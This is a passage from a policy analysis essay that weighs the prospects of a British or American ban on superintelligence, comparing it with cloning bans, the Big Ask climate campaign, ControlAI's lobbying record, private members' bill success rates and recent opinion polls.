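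The comparison between cloning and superintelligence is strongest on safety. Most Americans in the Future of Life Institute's poll also wanted developers to hold off on safety grounds. The main difference is that most of the scientists who knew how to clone a mammal did not want to clone a person, while many of those best placed to build superintelligence are trying to build it.

Detecting an offence would also have been fairly easy. A doctor who wanted to clone someone would need donated eggs, a laboratory and a woman willing to carry a pregnancy for nine months. A DNA test could then show whether the child was a clone. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company founded by a religious sect, announced the birth of a cloned girl, but it never allowed independent tests and few scientists believed it. Large AI training runs also leave traces, but no simple test would show whether a company had built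 a superintelligence.

A cloning ban can also keep working after someone breaks it. If a doctor had cloned a person illegally, the result would have been one child, perhaps with serious health problems. Campaigners who think a single superintelligence could endanger everyone need much stricter compliance than the cloning laws ever did.

The last difference is how easily legislators could protect useful research. The campaign group Human Genetics Alert objected in 2002 that British research on cloned embryos could immediately help scientists abroad to clone babies. The group was right that the techniques would improve. American scientists obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, and Chinese scientists cloned two monkeys by nuclear transfer in 2018. But nobody is known to have produced a cloned child, so Britain's ban on placing cloned embryos in a womb has held so far, even though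 the precursor techniques are available.

AI development has no obvious equivalent of placing an embryo in a womb. A company might reach superintelligence through a series of ordinary improvements to a general model, without taking a single step that a court could identify. Handing AI research over to AI is perhaps the closest equivalent, because a company has to choose to do it, but companies already do a good deal of it.

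### Did the bans prevent anything?

Human reproductive cloning has never succeeded, according to *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning* (Lin, 2026). This could be because the bans worked, or because cloning was so dangerous, and so few people wanted it, that the bans made no difference.

The danger was severe. The Bishop of Oxford told peers that producing Dolly took 277 attempts, and that cloned animals were often malformed or died early. Winston thought any attempt to clone a person then would almost certainly fail. Doctors also had their reputations to consider. *Lessons Learned from Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer* reports the American Society for Reproductive Medicine's conclusion that using the technique to treat infertility would be unethical. The stem cell society's 2021 guidelines forbid it.

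The United States has a large private fertility industry and no federal statute against cloning, yet no cloned child is known to have been born there either. This suggests that a national ban was not essential to preventing such births. The comparison is only a rough one, though, because several states have their own bans and the federal Food and Drug Administration claims the power to stop attempts.

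In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited as embryos. Official Chinese guidelines forbade this, and most scientists in the field thought it irresponsible. China's rules on reproductive cloning were similar at the time. *Variations and voids*, a survey of cloning laws, lists ministerial regulations there but no legislation. Guidelines and professional disapproval evidently did not stop a determined scientist once the technique had become easy enough. This makes it more likely that no cloned children have been born because cloning is difficult and dangerous, rather than because rules forbid it.

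Supporters of bans can instead conclude that the Chinese rules were too weak. A court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China has since made it a specific crime to implant edited or cloned embryos. Nobody can know whether such a law would have deterred him in 2018.

Better evidence could come from fertility clinics, if they kept records of how many people asked for cloning and why the clinics refused. Knowing whether would-be cloners chose countries according to their laws would also help. Brennan told peers that Severino Antinori, an Italian doctor who had promised to clone a baby, reportedly wanted to start work in Britain the day after the High Court ruling. The timing hints that the law mattered to him, but he enjoyed publicity and may not have been serious.

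The most informative test of whether the bans have prevented human cloning would come if cloning monkeys became about as safe as ordinary fertility treatment. If doctors then began to clone people, but only in countries without bans, the bans would explain much of the absence of cloning elsewhere. If nobody tried it anywhere, low demand would be the better explanation. If doctors tried it even where it was illegal, that would show the bans had depended on cloning being dangerous.

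On the existing evidence, danger and low demand probably did more than the bans to prevent human reproductive cloning. A ban on superintelligence could not rely on either. A doctor who tried to clone a child in 2001 would probably have ended up with a miscarriage or a very sick baby, and a ruined career, whereas an AI company that takes another step towards superintelligence usually gets a better product.

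## Whether parliamentary support leads to law

Britain outlawed reproductive cloning less than three weeks after a court exposed a gap in the law, because ministers wanted the ban. Ministers don't want to ban superintelligence, so supporters of a ban must either change the government's mind or defeat it in a vote. They have mostly tried to do this by collecting names. Several earlier British campaigns collected more names than ControlAI has, but not all of them led to a law.

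### What three advisers achieved

In a 2026 study, lgonza and a co-author tried to measure how well ControlAI's outreach campaign was doing. They disclose "an obvious potential conflict of interest" because of their ties to ControlAI, which had the chance to comment on their draft.

ControlAI's roughly three British advisers held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the cause signed after a meeting. This rate excludes anyone who signed by email or before the meeting started. At that rate, 160 meetings with one new politician each would have produced about 78 signatures. Many of the 125 signatories therefore probably needed little persuading or met ControlAI in groups.

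The study compares ControlAI with eight other campaigns. Zero Hour, a small group that has campaigned since 2020 for a Climate and Nature Bill, gained the support of 246 MPs and peers in about five and a half years, or roughly 45 a year. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. The Big Ask, Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law, signed up 412 MPs and ended with the Climate Change Act 2008. Some of the others are barely comparable because they sought pledges from people outside Parliament, such as voters for Greenpeace and local councillors for the Palestine Solidarity Campaign.

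ControlAI gathered 125 names in 16 months, or about 94 a year, which lgonza ranks among the fastest rates in the group. That ranking is fair, but it depends on how one counts. Only 93 of the 125 sit at Westminster, so ControlAI's pace there was about 70 a year, slower than the People's Pledge. The Big Ask was much faster than either, at about 275 a year. It had all 412 signatures after 18 months, though the study gives its duration as three and a half years, the time it took to get the Act.

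The claim that briefings use staff more efficiently than grassroots campaigning is also doubtful. ControlAI gained about 31 supporters a year for each adviser. Zero Hour, with the equivalent of one or two people working on Parliament, gained between 22 and 45 a year for each person.

ControlAI had a harder start than the other campaigns. It had no contacts in Parliament and no celebrity supporters, and few politicians had heard of its issue, whereas Boris Johnson signed the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch. The Big Ask only asked MPs to sign an early day motion, a kind of petition that commits them to very little. lgonza rates ControlAI's request as a "high" level of commitment, but that seems too high for a statement that asks Labour MPs to support Labour's own manifesto.

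### What the study can't show

Nobody measured what the politicians thought before and after their briefings, or compared them with similar politicians ControlAI had not briefed. Those who agreed to a meeting may have been worried about AI already. lgonza accepts that some might have reached the same views anyway, but argues that ControlAI must have been the main cause because legislators had spoken out like this only in Britain. This is decent evidence that ControlAI got them to speak publicly, but weaker evidence that the briefings changed anyone's mind.

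ControlAI could test this fairly cheaply in the next country it enters by inviting a random half of a list of legislators to briefings several months before the rest, then comparing the public statements of the two halves. The comparison would have to include legislators who declined the invitation, because counting only those who attended would favor the most receptive and again make the briefings look more persuasive than they were.

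The signatures also can't show how anyone would vote on a ban, because the statement asks only for regulation.

The eight campaigns are not typical. They were chosen for variety, and the paper describes all of them as well known and relatively successful, so the sample leaves out campaigns that collected a hundred signatures and then stalled. ControlAI's speed is more impressive when compared with successful campaigns, but the sample can't be used to estimate how often signatures lead to a law.

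Even these successful campaigns show the limits of parliamentary support. Zero Hour's supporters include 192 MPs, about four times as many as ControlAI had in May 2026, but Zero Hour's bill had not become law by then. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak but 49 after the 2024 election, when many Conservatives lost their seats. ControlAI's supporters come from several parties, so one party's defeat would affect its list less, but it will also lose names at the next election.

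The study concludes that funding ControlAI is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence. This goes far beyond its evidence, which is a count of staff and signatures. Judging cost-effectiveness would require knowing how much the campaign cost and how much it changed the chance of a law. The study itself lists the gap between sign-ups and policy among its limitations.

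### How often a private member's bill becomes law

MPs and peers introduced 2,516 private members' bills between 2010 and 2024, and 110 of them (about 4%) became law, according to the Institute for Government's *Private members' bills*. Only five of the 110 were Ten Minute Rule bills, the kind that Sobel introduced.

The Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills (PMBs)* gives figures by session, which add up to 806 Ten Minute Rule bills over the same period. Their success rate was therefore about 0.6%, or one in 160. None of the 254 introduced in the four sessions between late 2019 and 2024 became law. The Electoral Reform Society's *What is a Ten Minute Rule bill?* counts only 60 successes since 1945.

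Bills from the ballot did far better, with 83 of 220 (38%) succeeding. This is partly because they get priority on Fridays, and partly because government departments write some of them and hand them to MPs who did well in the lottery, so ministers support those bills from the start. Ministers also have to propose the money resolution that a bill needs if it involves new public spending. Success rates therefore mostly reflect which bills the government was willing to let through. Sobel's bill did not come from the ballot and the government opposes it, so its chance of becoming law is probably well below one in 160.

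Backbenchers can occasionally legislate against a government's wishes. In 2019 MPs twice took control of the Commons timetable and passed Acts meant to prevent Britain from leaving the EU without a deal. But they needed a majority of the House each time, and supporters of a superintelligence ban are far short of one.

### How the Big Ask became a government bill

Friends of the Earth had already supported several backbench bills, on subjects such as home energy and road traffic, with much less success. For its Big Ask campaign, it wanted a government bill from the beginning. Carter and Childs, in *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*, describe how it got one. Childs helped run the campaign and has an interest in its reputation, but Carbon Brief, a climate news site, gives a similar account of the main events.

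The campaigners wrote a two-page bill in early 2005, and three prominent backbenchers from different parties introduced it. They used it to publicise the idea, while local groups got people to send their MPs postcards. About 200 postcards seemed enough to persuade an MP to sign the early day motion, so the groups aimed for that number in as many constituencies as possible. By November 2006, about 130,000 people had contacted their MP, and constituents had personally lobbied 620 of the 646 MPs.

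Well over half of the Commons, 380 MPs, had signed by 1 September 2006, but the Labour government was still resisting. That day David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, appeared with the director of Friends of the Earth to call for a bill. The Liberal Democrats' environment spokesman backed one too. David Miliband, the environment secretary, said privately, "We cannot be seen to be the only party not supporting this idea". Within six weeks he had promised legislation. When MPs voted on the strengthened bill two years later, only three opposed it.

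A majority of MPs had signed without getting a bill, but competition between the parties then produced one in six weeks. The signatures probably still mattered, because Cameron could see from them that many of his own MPs would follow him. He also had his own reason to act, since he was using the environment to make his party look more modern. The Energy Institute adds that Labour was probably afraid the Conservatives would call it anti-business, and that Cameron's promise of support removed that risk.

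Other events also helped. Carter and Childs mention Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*, worsening British emissions and the Stern report, which warned that climate change could badly damage the economy. Labour might have legislated without the Big Ask, though probably later and perhaps with a different kind of law.

### Which of those conditions exist now

Supporters of a superintelligence ban can point to alarming events of their own, above all the Hugging Face break-in and the AI Security Institute's November letter, and they have allies in several parties. But only about 46 MPs were on ControlAI's list in May, compared with 412 who backed the Big Ask. Constituents have also put far less pressure on MPs than they did for the Big Ask, and their emails have produced only a handful of signatures.

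The biggest gap in support for a ban is among leaders of large opposition parties, none of whom appears to have backed one. Ministers therefore have little reason to fear being the last to support a ban. ControlAI might gain more from persuading one opposition leader than from persuading another 50 backbenchers, although a longer list of backbenchers would make the leader easier to persuade.

A ban also lacks business support. In 2005 a group of energy companies asked for annual emissions targets to give them more certainty before investing in low-carbon technology. The heads of leading AI companies have asked governments for safeguards and common testing standards, but not for a ban. In this respect, binding regulation resembles the climate bill more than a ban does.

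The climate bill was unusually easy for MPs to accept. It set targets without specifying how to meet them, so an MP could support it without taking a side on nuclear power or imposing immediate costs on voters. A bill that banned only superintelligence would have some of the same appeal, since nobody would have to stop selling anything. ControlAI's draft gives MPs much more to object to, including life sentences and rules on precursors.

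Friends of the Earth later tried to repeat the campaign across Europe, with less success. Organising pressure on individual MPs was difficult in countries where voters choose between party lists. ControlAI may have the same trouble in Germany, where party lists fill many of the seats.

### What the polls say about a ban

Cameron and Miliband both thought climate policy could affect how people voted. Most of the evidence on whether superintelligence could do the same comes from the United States. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives voters a choice between several policies, and Common Dreams reports a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, on the Sanders–Casar proposal. The latest British poll on a ban appears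 to be in ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), which is almost two years old.

| Poll | Date and sample | Question, in summary | Result | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, UK | 16–17 January 2025; 2,344 adults | Prohibit AI that could become smarter than humans | 60% support | ControlAI |
| AI Policy Institute, US | 10–11 June 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, or require safety standards | Standards 66%, ban 21% | AI Policy Institute |
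| AI Policy Institute, US | Same | The same ban, or no regulation | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% | AI Policy Institute |
| Data for Progress, US | September 2026; more than 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose | Not named by Common Dreams |
| Bryson Gillette, US | Late September 2026; 1,000 registered voters | Companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% oppose | Apparently the firm itself |

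Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, most voters preferred a ban to no rules, but voters preferred safety standards to a ban by three to one. The Data for Progress question asked about the pause and the permanent ban together, and doesn't seem to have offered regulation as an option. The 68% support it found, including 63% among Republicans, is good evidence that voters don't find the proposal outrageous, but it doesn't show that most of them prefer a ban to regulation.

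In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% also agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. This is similar to the temporary ban that only 21% chose over standards. People often agree with a statement that sounds reasonable when they are given no alternative. The standards option also included rules to stop AI from evading human control, so many people may have thought it would protect them just as well.

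Other American polls fit this pattern. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64% wanted an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe, and 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development. Many respondents must have supported both, so they probably distinguish less sharply between a moratorium and strict regulation than the campaigns do.

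In a British poll, the ban on smarter-than-human AI was less popular than ControlAI's other proposals. Of those polled, 63% would prohibit AI that could repeatedly improve itself, 75% would prohibit AI that could break out of its environment, and 82% wanted compulsory testing of advanced models. An MP guided by this poll would start with testing. Support for a ban may have risen since the July break-in, but a new poll would be needed to confirm that.

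### How much voters care

A politician can safely ignore a popular policy if few people base their vote on it. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 8,559 Americans in January and found that AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance, though it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year.

Other polls make AI look more pressing, but they didn't require people to choose between AI and issues such as the cost of living. In May, Balara (2026) reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that 77% of registered voters thought federal action on AI regulation was extremely or very urgent. In June, 74% of voters polled by the AI Policy Institute expected AI to become a more important political issue, but this was a prediction about politics, not a statement of their own priorities. No comparable British ranking seems to be available.

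An Associated Press poll in October found that Americans had little confidence in either party to manage AI, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). A party could still win voters' trust on the issue, as Cameron tried to do with climate change. Climate wasn't a major issue in British politics when Friends of the Earth thought of the Big Ask campaign in 2004, so AI's low ranking among issues now doesn't rule out a law in a few years.

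Mousicos suggested before the November midterms that worry about AI might influence who controlled Congress. Democrats won, but it's hard to attribute that to worry about superintelligence. Common Dreams described data centres as the AI issue that had come to dominate the election season, and people who don't want a data centre near their home may have no opinion on superintelligence.

### Could a failed ban bill still help?

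A bill can fail and still influence the government. The Institute for Government notes that backbenchers often use private members' bills to make the case for a change in the law, and Sobel wants his to make ministers confront the threat. In 2018 a single MP, Sir Christopher Chope, blocked a bill against upskirting (secretly taking photographs under someone's clothes), and the government then introduced its own. But ministers had already supported the blocked bill, so this case shows only that a government can revive a proposal it already supports.

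The People's Pledge, which campaigned for an EU referendum, is a better example of pressure working on a reluctant government. In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied their party to vote for a referendum. The Commons rejected the motion, but in 2013 Cameron, the prime minister, promised a referendum, which he held in 2016. Cameron was also losing voters to the anti-EU party UKIP, and no party poses a similar threat to Burnham over superintelligence.

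In both cases the government eventually did what the failed proposal had asked for. Supporters of Sobel's bill may have to settle for less and hope that ministers who refuse a ban will offer compulsory testing or a shutdown power instead. Sociologists call it a radical flank effect when a more extreme demand makes a moderate one look reasonable. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports experiments in which radical tactics, such as damaging property, had this effect on public opinion, but a radical agenda did not. Introducing a bill is a conventional tactic, even when its goal is radical, so the experiments give supporters little reason to expect the same benefit.

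Some developments since September look encouraging, such as the powers over AI companies that ministers proposed in October, but they may not be a result of Sobel's bill. Burnham had begun to give AI more weight before Sobel introduced it, and ministers were also reacting to the summer's incidents. In the United States, several narrower proposals came before the Sanders–Casar bill, including a bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act that Fortune reported in July. Casar's planned bill on self-improvement is more plausibly an indirect effect of the larger bill, since it would keep part of it, but he has yet to introduce it.

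A ban bill may also be easier for ministers to reject, because they can seem reasonable in opposing life sentences for AI researchers. If Sobel had used his ten minutes to propose compulsory testing, they would have had to explain why they opposed something close to Labour's own promise. Supporters of a ban can reply that ministers had put off that promise for two years before anyone introduced a ban, so a milder bill might just have attracted less attention.

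If the indirect route works, it may weaken support for a ban. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 57% would ban local data centres if the alternative was to allow them without AI rules, but only 38% would if the alternative included safeguards. A government that introduced testing and a shutdown power might similarly satisfy many people who now support a ban on superintelligence. Campaigners who mainly want binding rules for AI companies could count that as a success. Those who think nobody can control superintelligence would have less support for a ban, while companies would still be trying to build it.

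Ministers have not offered that compromise so far, having turned down both a kill switch and compulsory testing.
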